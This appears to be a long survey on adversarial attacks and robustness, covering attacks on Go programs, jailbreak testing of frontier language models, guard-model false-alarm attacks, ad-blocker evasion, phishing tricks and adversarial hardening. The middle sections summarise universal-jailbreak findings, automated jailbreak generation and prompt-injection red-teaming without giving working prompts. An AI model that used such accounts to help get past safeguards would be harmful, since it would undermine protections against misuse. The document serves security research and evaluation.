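The organisers began with a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the pictures, and the other two made small changes to the pixels. When allowed to abstain on 20% of the pictures, an ordinary ImageNet network scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% against all three. The organisers began verifying the result and preparing the full contest, which appears never to have opened.

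A perfect score in the warm-up would not have meant much by itself, because Brown and colleagues describe a defence of a few lines of code that stops both pixel attacks without solving the underlying problem. It adds random noise to each picture and rounds the model's scores to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the boundary between the two labels, which one attack traces, and the rounding hides how the scores respond to small changes, which the other attack measures. Testing whether Qin and Uesato had done better would have required attackers who could adapt to each defence.

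### Any legal move: attacks on Go programs

In board games, the rules determine what an attacker may submit and whether the attack succeeded. An opponent in Go may make any legal move, and the final score shows who won. But losing a game is not always an error, because the opponent may simply be stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore looked for an attacker that beats the program but loses to strong human players whom the program beats.

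Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches possible continuations. It plays better the more steps it searches. The researchers could run the network on any position but had no access to its internal parameters. They trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that opponent rather than to play well in general.

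The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched program. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

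With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, even though amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

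KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated nine rounds of training between attacker and defender. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual kind of neural network, in case that design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against all three.

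| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
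| After nine rounds of training | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The program trained for nine rounds could beat all the attackers it had trained against. The two attackers that beat it used slightly different rings, which a human player would find no harder to handle. One needed 26% of the computation used to train the defender, and the other needed less than 5%. The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% in the table shows, but none removed the weakness.

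How well a program does against ordinary opponents may be a poor guide to how well it does against an attacker. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes programs for a card game that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an attacker trained to beat them. Each defence was trained only once, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Any prompt, but a useful answer

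Someone using a language model may also type anything, but typing the prompt is only half of the attack. The answer has to help the attacker. If $U$ is the set of all possible prompts and $H$ the set of answers that would help someone do harm, the attacker looks for a prompt $x$ such that

$$x \in U, \qquad f(x) \in H$$

When the input is unrestricted, the constraint applies to the outcome instead. A model that repeats dangerous text supplied by the user has produced harmful output, but the user has gained nothing. Deciding what belongs in $H$ is difficult. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even people have trouble judging whether bomb instructions would work unless they are experts.

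Some testers count universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on a wide range of harmful requests. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one domain. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of publicly known techniques and 500 expert-guided combinations on each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

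| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini and that some jailbreaks are more serious than others. An attacker who can use any of the four models faces only the lowest of these costs.

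Two models resisted all 1,500 attacks, but other testers had more success with one of them. According to OpenAI documentation cited by Penligent, a security vendor, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had deliberately used a basic set of attacks and presented its test as a minimum standard.

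GPT-5.5, the previous model, had done no better against the institute's experts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the experts found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

The best-defended models now take longer to break. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. But the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The time needed also depends on the kind of request. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects, because developers had concentrated their defences on a few dangerous areas.

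Developers often publish a refusal rate instead of a time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are averages over prepared attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The Go programs also did well against attacks their developers already had.

OpenAI has also trained attackers and defenders together, much as Tseng and colleagues did for Go. The attacking model in *GPT-Red* (2026) earns a reward for causing a real failure, such as getting a defender to follow instructions an outsider planted. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and still completing their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. Their robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily. The results in Go suggest that a harder test would be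 to train a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender.

### Is the problem too vague to solve?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models has made hardly any progress on security in the worst case, and that the shift away from simple classifiers is partly to blame. They divide the difficulty into three parts:

- The problems are harder to define. "Harmful" has no formal meaning, and no natural limit on the prompt plays the part that $\epsilon$ plays for images. Robustness within a norm ball was never enough for security, but it was necessary, and it allowed researchers to compare methods.
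- They are harder to solve. Text changes in whole words, so gradients are much less useful for finding the worst input. At the time, human experts found stronger attacks than programs did.
- Results are harder to evaluate. Testers often use another language model as the judge, and some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

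Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which look harder. They accept that this may explain part of the change. Another is that preventing a behaviour should be easier than classifying correctly. An image classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, whatever the context. But an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, which makes that rule hard to define and to test.

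The most direct reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true of ordinary attempts but not of the worst case, and later evidence supports both points. A test in which one model is over fifty times as expensive to break as another measures a real difference, even if "harmful" has no formal definition. But expert attackers succeeded against one of the models that had looked unbreakable.

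Their point about human experts has held up less well, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The method makes testing easier to repeat, but it also helps attackers.

The example of Go suggests that a clear definition would not be enough. Everyone agrees on which moves are legal and who has won, and an automated attacker can play thousands of games, but the defences still failed. Rando and colleagues recommend working on small, precisely defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding, but warn that even these may remain unsolved for a long time.

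### Cost to first success

Since practically every model fails on some input, testers should measure how much effort it takes to find the first failure, and state whether they counted hours of expert work, queries, computation or money. For Go, Tseng and colleagues measure the computation needed to train a winning attacker and the extra search the defender needs to overcome the attack. They also ask whether the program makes losing blunders that a person would avoid.

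If nobody succeeds, the amount spent is only a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack. FAR.AI's "over $14,200" is such a bound, and it will rise if the search continues without success.

A model that refused every request would also have an unlimited cost to first success. The test therefore needs something like the 80% rule in the bird-or-bicycle contest. Testers could require a language model to properly answer a minimum share of harmless requests, including ones about chemistry or computer security. They should also report the abstention or refusal rate next to the cost, since a developer can raise the cost just by making the model refuse more often.

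Even a long unbroken record supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose that $N$ independent attacks have all failed and that each had the same chance $p$ of success. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out only values of $p$ above roughly

$$\frac{3}{N}$$

For 1,500 failed attacks, this is 0.2%. If $p$ were 0.2%, an attacker who made another 1,500 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation also doesn't apply to attacks of a different kind, which testers used to get past GPT-5.6 Sol.

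A record measured in days, like the contest's 90 days, means even less unless the organisers report how many people tried and for how long. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weaknesses. But most of them wanted a playing partner or a tool for analysing their games. The first program trained specifically to beat KataGo needed about 20 days of computation on a single graphics processor.

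## Which constraints bind real attackers

A constraint binds an attacker only if breaking it would spoil the attack. Spammers, pirates and phone thieves all have reasons to fool a classifier, but none of them has to hide a change from someone who has the original input. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found none. Many attackers do benefit from subtlety, because they can deny the attack more easily and it may work for longer before anyone detects it. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a more visible one or start from another input.

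### Stop signs, licence plates and cheques

Gilmer and colleagues examined the attacks that papers on norm-ball defences mention most often and asked whether an attacker would choose a small perturbation over other ways to reach the stated goal.

In the best-known example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that driverless cars fail to recognise it. Researchers have done this with stickers, which were conspicuous and took a lot of effort and expertise. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every sign detector, in any light and from any angle. Cars also have to cope with signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians whose T-shirts show a speed limit, so designers need controls that keep the car safe when sign recognition fails. Stickers may also be unreliable against real cars. In the 2024 tests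 on commercial systems, published attacks succeeded much less often overall than on academic models.

A subtler attack can still serve an attacker better, because people notice a missing stop sign and may report it. An attacker who wants to harm only driverless cars, and keep doing so for weeks, would leave the sign readable to people. But the change wouldn't have to be invisible, because drivers pay little attention to scratches or an old sticker.

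A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines might use a licence plate that looks normal but that the camera's software misreads. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car for something else. But a reading error only guarantees that a person will review the photograph. A retractable cover, fake mud or a spray that overexposes the plate would prevent both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

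Similarly, a forger might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank employee who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch and reverse the payment. Ordinary forgery, which writes the larger amount on the cheque, could survive that check. An indistinguishable perturbation is a poor choice for both the driver and the forger, because anyone who checks the machine's answer will see the correct one.

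The same is true of an intruder at a guarded checkpoint, who would do better with a lifelike disguise than with patterned glasses. Malware authors have even less use for small changes. They have no reason to start from a random file in the defender's training data, and they already write viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the decryption code from copy to copy.

Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and have no data on how often attackers choose each method. They make the standard rules look implausible in these cases, but one good counterexample would show that the rules sometimes apply.

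### Ad blocking as a counterexample

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) offers ad blocking as such a counterexample. Most ad blockers recognise adverts by their web addresses and by the page's code. Publishers keep changing the code to get around them, so some newer blockers use an image classifier to examine what the page looks like. Websites and advertising networks that want their adverts seen have a reason to attack this classifier.

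The situation of advertising networks trying to evade ad blockers closely matches the strict rules. A network has to get a specific advert past the blocker and cannot keep trying others until one passes. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so the network can download it, study its code and prepare the attack in advance. The network also doesn't want users to notice the attack, because a spoiled page would drive them away. It can't remove the label that identifies the advert, because regulators require adverts to be clearly recognisable.

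Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven classifiers. Three searched the images on a page for AdChoices, a standard label on adverts. Three examined the frames in which pages display adverts, and one examined a screenshot of the whole page.

| Classifier | What it looks for | Change allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | AdChoices logo | Up to 3 blank rows or columns added | 100% |
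| SIFT, which matches distinctive points | AdChoices logo with text | L2 distance up to 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | L2 distance up to 2.0 | 100% |
| YOLOv3, frame version | AdChoices logo in a frame | Up to 4 out of 255 per pixel | 100% |
| ResNet | Advert in a frame | Up to 2 out of 255 | 100% |
| Percival | Large advert in a frame | Up to 2 out of 255 | 100% |
| YOLOv3, page version | Adverts in a screenshot | Publisher lays a 99% transparent mask over the page | 100% |
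| The same | The same | Publisher alters a strip below adverts on the BBC's site, up to 3 out of 255 | 100% |
| The same | The same | Network applies one pattern to all its adverts on the BBC's site, up to 4 out of 255 | 95% |

The samples were small, with 41 logos, 39 adverts in frames and 30 in screenshots of news sites. Some classifiers were also weak on unaltered images, and ResNet missed 21 of the 39 adverts in frames. But an ad network that must show one of the other 18 still needs an attack to get it past ResNet.

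The page version was the hardest to attack, because a publisher controls only the page and an ad network controls only the adverts. Tramèr and colleagues therefore optimised a single mask over 200 screenshots, so that it would work whatever the other party displayed. The mask takes up 20 kilobytes, and any publisher could reuse it. The task is harder for a network, and the researchers found it difficult to make one pattern that would hide every advert on every site, so the last row covers only the BBC.

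The attack's success rates are more certain than this attacker's need for an indistinguishable change. Tramèr and colleagues assumed that a change with a small norm would be imperceptible and did not test this on people. In the bird survey, participants noticed changes of 4 out of 255 more than half the time. Users see only the altered advert, so a little graininess would probably not bother them. But the advertiser has the original and pays for it to look right, which is a better reason for a strict limit.

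Publishers also have an easier way to evade ad blockers. Facebook keeps rewriting the hidden code that displays the word "Sponsored" above its adverts. Users see no difference, but the changes routinely defeat uBlock, a popular ad blocker. Publishers have little need to alter pixels as long as blockers rely on page code. Tramèr and colleagues argue that blockers must judge only the finished image if they want to stop competing with publishers over code. If blockers did that, publishers would need to alter pixels.

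Radio may be a cleaner example. AdblockRadio listens to a station and lowers the volume during adverts. The station sends listeners only sound, so it has no page code to rewrite. Tramèr and colleagues got adverts in a demonstration recording past the program by adding almost inaudible noise. Even here, the station could instead ask the advertiser to re-record the advert to sound more like ordinary speech.

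Ad blocking therefore shows that a real attacker can come close to the strict rules, but only when the attacker has a fixed input, can inspect the model, must please an audience and has no easier method. Malware authors can also inspect the antivirus software they attack, but nobody minds what malware looks like. The harasser has a fixed input, the photograph, but can't inspect the filter because it runs on the network's own computers, and viewers will accept a border around the image.

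### Harmless pictures that set off a safety filter

The ad-blocking study also describes the opposite attack, in which one Facebook user posts an altered picture that makes the blocker hide another user's post. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for guard models, which screen pictures and text before an AI system processes them. The attacker, perhaps a competitor of the service, puts altered photographs of everyday scenes online. When someone downloads one and asks an image editor to brighten it, the guard model rejects the request as violent or sexual.

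The attacker can't know what the user will ask. Shi and colleagues therefore changed the photographs so that the guard model's internal representation of them moved towards those of many prohibited pictures. Imitating one prohibited picture gave a success rate of 38%, and imitating a hundred gave 85%. They tested four guard models with realistic requests not used to make the attack. Changes of up to 8 out of 255 caused a false alarm 70% to 81% of the time, and changes of up to 16 did so 76% to 86% of the time.

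Shi and colleagues require the changes to be imperceptible so that people keep sharing the pictures. But the attacker chooses the photograph and users never see the original, so the picture only has to look like one worth using, which puts the attack in the non-suspicious tier. The changes are probably visible anyway. Shi and colleagues did not test them on people, and in the bird survey over 80% of the pictures altered by up to 8 looked altered to participants.

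Other limits matter more to this attacker. The method requires access to the guard model's internals, and pictures made for one model fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this low transfer rate as an advantage for a competitor, whose own filter would keep working. It also means a service can make the attack much harder by keeping its guard model private. The attack also depends on many users picking the altered pictures from everything else online and not trying another picture after a rejection. Shi and colleagues show that the attack works on the models but report no case of anyone using it.

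### What practitioners see

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines how attacks on deployed systems work and presents three main case studies. Several of the researchers work for technology or security companies.

The first describes how Facebook fights spam, with four layers of defence:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and so blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
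2. The access layer looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen permissions.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a nudity classifier.

Most evasion research studies only the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. These layers make it much harder for a harasser to find, by trial and error, a version of a photograph that gets through, but they don't change what the photograph must show.

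In the second case study, researchers looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 inputs that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers used simple tricks, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Some pages had no logo, and one misspelled "password" as "Passwrd".

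These phishers wanted victims to believe the page and type in a password, so they faced the non-suspicious and content constraints together. They evidently thought a blurred logo was believable enough. But the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it leaves out the attacks that worked best. A skilled attacker would try to get the page classified as harmless with high confidence. The researchers also chose their candidates by eye, which favours visible tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure how the attackers made these pages.

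The third case study was a 2021 competition in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The ranking by queries did not account for time or human effort. The team with 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The winners were two people who relied on detailed knowledge of web code and waited until day 42, the last day, to submit their final version. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated its attack and may have done little work by hand.

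The entrants rewrote the code behind a page so that it still displayed identically, which is a stricter visual standard than most image researchers impose. Facebook hides its "Sponsored" labels from ad blockers in the same way, and the researchers who hid white text in their papers in 2025 also relied on the difference between a file and what people see on the screen. All three hid their changes from people without adding faint noise to an image.

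Research on attacks and defences has focused mostly on images. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% used image data, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real systems.

### How much access attackers have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They asked who can reach a system's training data, inputs, outputs and the model itself, and compared the answers with what six common types of attack require. Each of the six, including evasion with and without knowledge of the model's internals, was possible against some of the systems. But research usually assumed that attackers had more access than real systems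 allowed. Companies tended either to let outsiders send inputs and see outputs or to give them no access, and studies of black-box evasion assumed more queries than most attackers could make.

The survey measured opportunities for attack, so it can't show how many attacks took place. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. The survey's results support strict limits on queries in robustness tests, but they have little bearing on how visible a change to an input may be.

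An attacker's tier also doesn't depend on whether they compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, but who has the same action space as one using gradients. A publisher who rewrites page code without any mathematics may still have to meet the strictest visual constraint.

More recent work has not filled the gap in the evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that real attackers can't see the internals of a deployed intrusion detector and that outsiders can't normally query one. It also repeats an earlier observation that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, but it adds no new search of incident records.

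### When a robust model is worth its cost

If few attackers use small perturbations, a company may lose more from a robust model's extra mistakes than it gains in security. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, express this as a calculation. Suppose that a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks, that the ordinary model has accuracy $A$ and that robust training lowers this accuracy by $z$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while attacks fool the robust one no more often than other inputs do. If every mistake costs the same, the two models are equally good when

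$$z = pA$$

With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

Real robust models do much worse under attack than this assumes. Let $r$ be the robust accuracy, and let a successful attack cost $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake. The robust model then pays for itself when

$$p\,k\,r > (1-p)\,z$$

The most robust CIFAR10 model in Bunzel's comparison has $r = 75.28\%$ and is 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best undefended one. If all mistakes cost the same, attacks would have to make up more than 7% of inputs to justify using the robust model. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, 0.8% is enough, and if it costs a hundred times as much, less than 0.1% is enough. Such ratios are realistic in some businesses. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest borrower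 may repay a loan approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

All these figures are for an attacker who stays inside the norm ball. If the attacker can instead draw a line across the picture, $r$ may fall close to zero, and the robust model then loses accuracy for almost no benefit. The defender therefore has to know the attacker's tier before doing the calculation.

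Raff and colleagues also examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks. In one, criminals in China made $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government face check and issue false invoices. They needed to fool only the machine. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or registration in person, which would have made the fraud harder without a more robust face classifier. In another case, a sticker on a hat stopped software from recognising the wearer's face, but it would also have drawn attention to a wearer trying to go unnoticed.

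Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful in two situations: after someone has stolen the model or its data, and when the model runs on users' own devices, where a motivated attacker can take it apart. One example was Cylance, an antivirus product whose detector accepted malware if someone added text from its list of trusted programs. Ad blockers, the case that Tramèr and colleagues chose, also run on users' devices, so Raff and colleagues' criteria would support robust models there too. In other situations, they recommend restricting who can use the model, checking a random sample of its decisions and retraining it regularly, so that an attack soon stops working.

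Their conclusion that most companies don't need robust models depends on how likely each attack is, which they estimated by judgement. A company that knows how often people attack it can use its own figures instead.

### Attacks that nobody has recorded

Many companies don't know this, and public records help little. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But an attack enters the database only if someone notices and reports it. If one evasion in a hundred led to a report, two reports would represent about 200 attacks.

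The missing attacks also probably differ from the recorded ones. An analyst can see a blurred logo, but may have no reason to suspect a page that looks normal and has been approved by the detector. Records therefore probably overstate the share of crude, visible attacks. In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

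Attack costs may fall as well. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common trace, not calculating an adversarial example. Automation could make such tools cheaper, and some attacks, such as the mask that any publisher could lay over a page, need to be built only once. For language models, the UK's AI Security Institute has already automated part of the work that human experts used to do.

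Raff and colleagues accept this argument for the long term. As a company fixes its ordinary weaknesses, they write, attacks on its models will eventually become the easiest route in. They advise governments, banks and model suppliers to prepare first, because successful attacks on them would be worth the most. Long-lived products may also need early testing, since a car maker can't replace its cameras as quickly as a website can retrain a filter.

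But the same reasoning could justify preparing for any imaginable attacker, and predictions in this area have been poor. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues collected in 2022 suggests the actual share was far lower. A defender who tests against a stronger attacker than any on record should be able to explain what that attacker would gain and why simpler methods would no longer work.

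### Working out the tier

A defender can usually infer which constraint applies from the attacker's goal, who might interfere, and what else the attacker could do. The goal determines whether the attacker needs one particular input, any input with a certain payload, or neither. The strictest constraint applies only if someone who might interfere has the original input.

| Attacker | Input the attacker must use | Who could stop or undo the attack | Simple method | Likely tier |
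|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoiding fines | The car's own plate | Police, staff who review photographs | Fake mud | Non-suspicious |
| Phisher | Any page that collects passwords | The victim | Blurred logo | Non-suspicious and content-constrained |
| Advertising network | A client's advert | Users, the client | Rewritten page code | Close to indistinguishable |
| Spreader of altered photographs | Any photograph people will use | Users who choose pictures | Unknown | Non-suspicious |
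| Invoice fraudster | Anything the face check accepts | Nobody | Deepfake | Unconstrained |

The column of simple methods shows what to fix first. Making an ad blocker resist pixel changes is of little use if publishers can still get past it by rewriting their code, and a more robust plate reader still can't read a plate covered in mud. Once the defender blocks the simplest method, the attacker may switch to one in a different tier. If ad blockers stopped reading page code, for example, publishers would have to alter the visible page, and small perturbations would matter much more.

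## Whether robustness in one tier carries over to another

A proven guarantee carries over from one tier to another if the first tier's action space contains the second's, because a model's true accuracy can only fall or stay level as the action space grows. For example, a filter that withstands every content-preserving change to 60% of photographs also withstands every invisible change to at least 60% of them. But a filter that withstands every invisible change to 60% of photographs may withstand every content-preserving change to anywhere from none to 60% of them.

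Guarantees for norm balls cover less than their names suggest. For a change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ colour values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

For CIFAR10 images, a guarantee for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, covers all L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the L2 limit of 0.5 that testers often use. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 guarantee would need a radius of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74, to cover the usual L-infinity ball. A model with a guarantee at the usual limit in one norm may still fail the usual test in the other.

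Most defended models have no robustness guarantee. Adversarial training corrects a model's answers on the inputs that one attack found. The model may learn something general from them and resist attacks outside the allowed set. It may also fail on inputs inside the set that the training attack never produced, as the Go programs did against slightly different rings. Researchers cannot predict from containment which will happen, so they have to measure it.

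### Training on cheap, invalid samples

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured whether robustness carries over in three domains with seven datasets. Realistic attacks, such as altering malware while keeping it working, took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per sample as the fastest unrealistic attack in the same domain. The researchers hardened models by training them on quickly made adversarial examples that broke the domain's rules, then attacked the models with realistic ones.

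For text, the low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy" for "poorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The table gives the accuracy under attack of a small language model that was trained for one round on ordinary text and four on altered text.

| Dataset | Attack in the test | No hardening | Hardened with DeepWordBug | Hardened with TextFooler |
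|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

The easier-to-generate samples always helped, but they gave only 12% to 56% of the improvement from TextFooler samples. Training for 20 rounds instead of five did not make them as effective. Hardening with TextFooler also worked against PWWS, an attack not used in training.

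Calling TextFooler "realistic" is an overstatement, since Morris and colleagues found that many of its replacements change the meaning. And a misspelling like "pKorly" can be realistic, because a spammer would send it if customers could still read it. The text experiment is therefore better evidence about transfer between two kinds of edit than about transfer from invalid inputs to valid ones.

The second domain was botnet detection, where a classifier tries to detect traffic from hijacked computers. Its features depend on one another. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, produces samples that satisfy such rules, while every sample from ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) broke them. Yet hardening with PGD raised accuracy against FENCE on the three datasets from 0%, 71% and 85% to 100%,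 the same as hardening with FENCE itself. It also reduced the detectors' performance on unaltered traffic less than hardening with FENCE did.

FENCE alters feature lists rather than real traffic, so this result concerns one attack that should be feasible in practice. One of the detectors was also poor to begin with, ranking a random botnet sample above a random normal one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

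In the third domain, Windows malware, training a detector on easily generated samples barely improved its robustness to the realistic attack, AIMED. AIMED alters program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. PGD and MoEvA2, which generated the easier samples, alter only the feature list. MoEvA2 can follow rules about which features may change together, but that doesn't guarantee that a working program matches the result. The researchers made the training samples from 1,500 malicious files.

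| Samples used for hardening | Samples that obeyed the known rules | Time per sample | Accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 0.002 seconds | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | not reported | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 36 seconds | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 45.3 seconds | 95.24% |

Raising the number of low-compute samples to 6,000 made no difference. MoEvA2 with rules did no better than PGD, although its samples satisfied every rule the researchers had written down and it took nearly as long as AIMED. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers made the PGD samples on a separate neural network. This may have weakened them. MoEvA2 needs no gradient, so its failure must have another cause.

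AIMED's 95% accuracy was measured against the same attack that supplied the training samples. The study tested hardened text models against a second realistic attack, but it did not do this for the hardened malware detector.

AIMED was also more practical than the time ratio of 22,650 suggests. At 45.3 seconds each, 1,500 samples take about 19 hours. Adversarial training that makes a new sample from every file in every round would take much longer. With 75,000 files, one round would take 39 days on a single machine.

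### Direction, size and coverage

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the cheap and realistic attacks moved each input. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They measured size by what they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{d(x, x')}{d(x, x_{nn})}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input and $x_{nn}$ is the nearest original input that the model correctly assigns to the class the attacker wants. For malware, $x_{nn}$ is the nearest harmless program. The distances are between feature lists or, for text, between the model's internal representations.

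| Data | Similarity of direction | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack | Benefit of cheap samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

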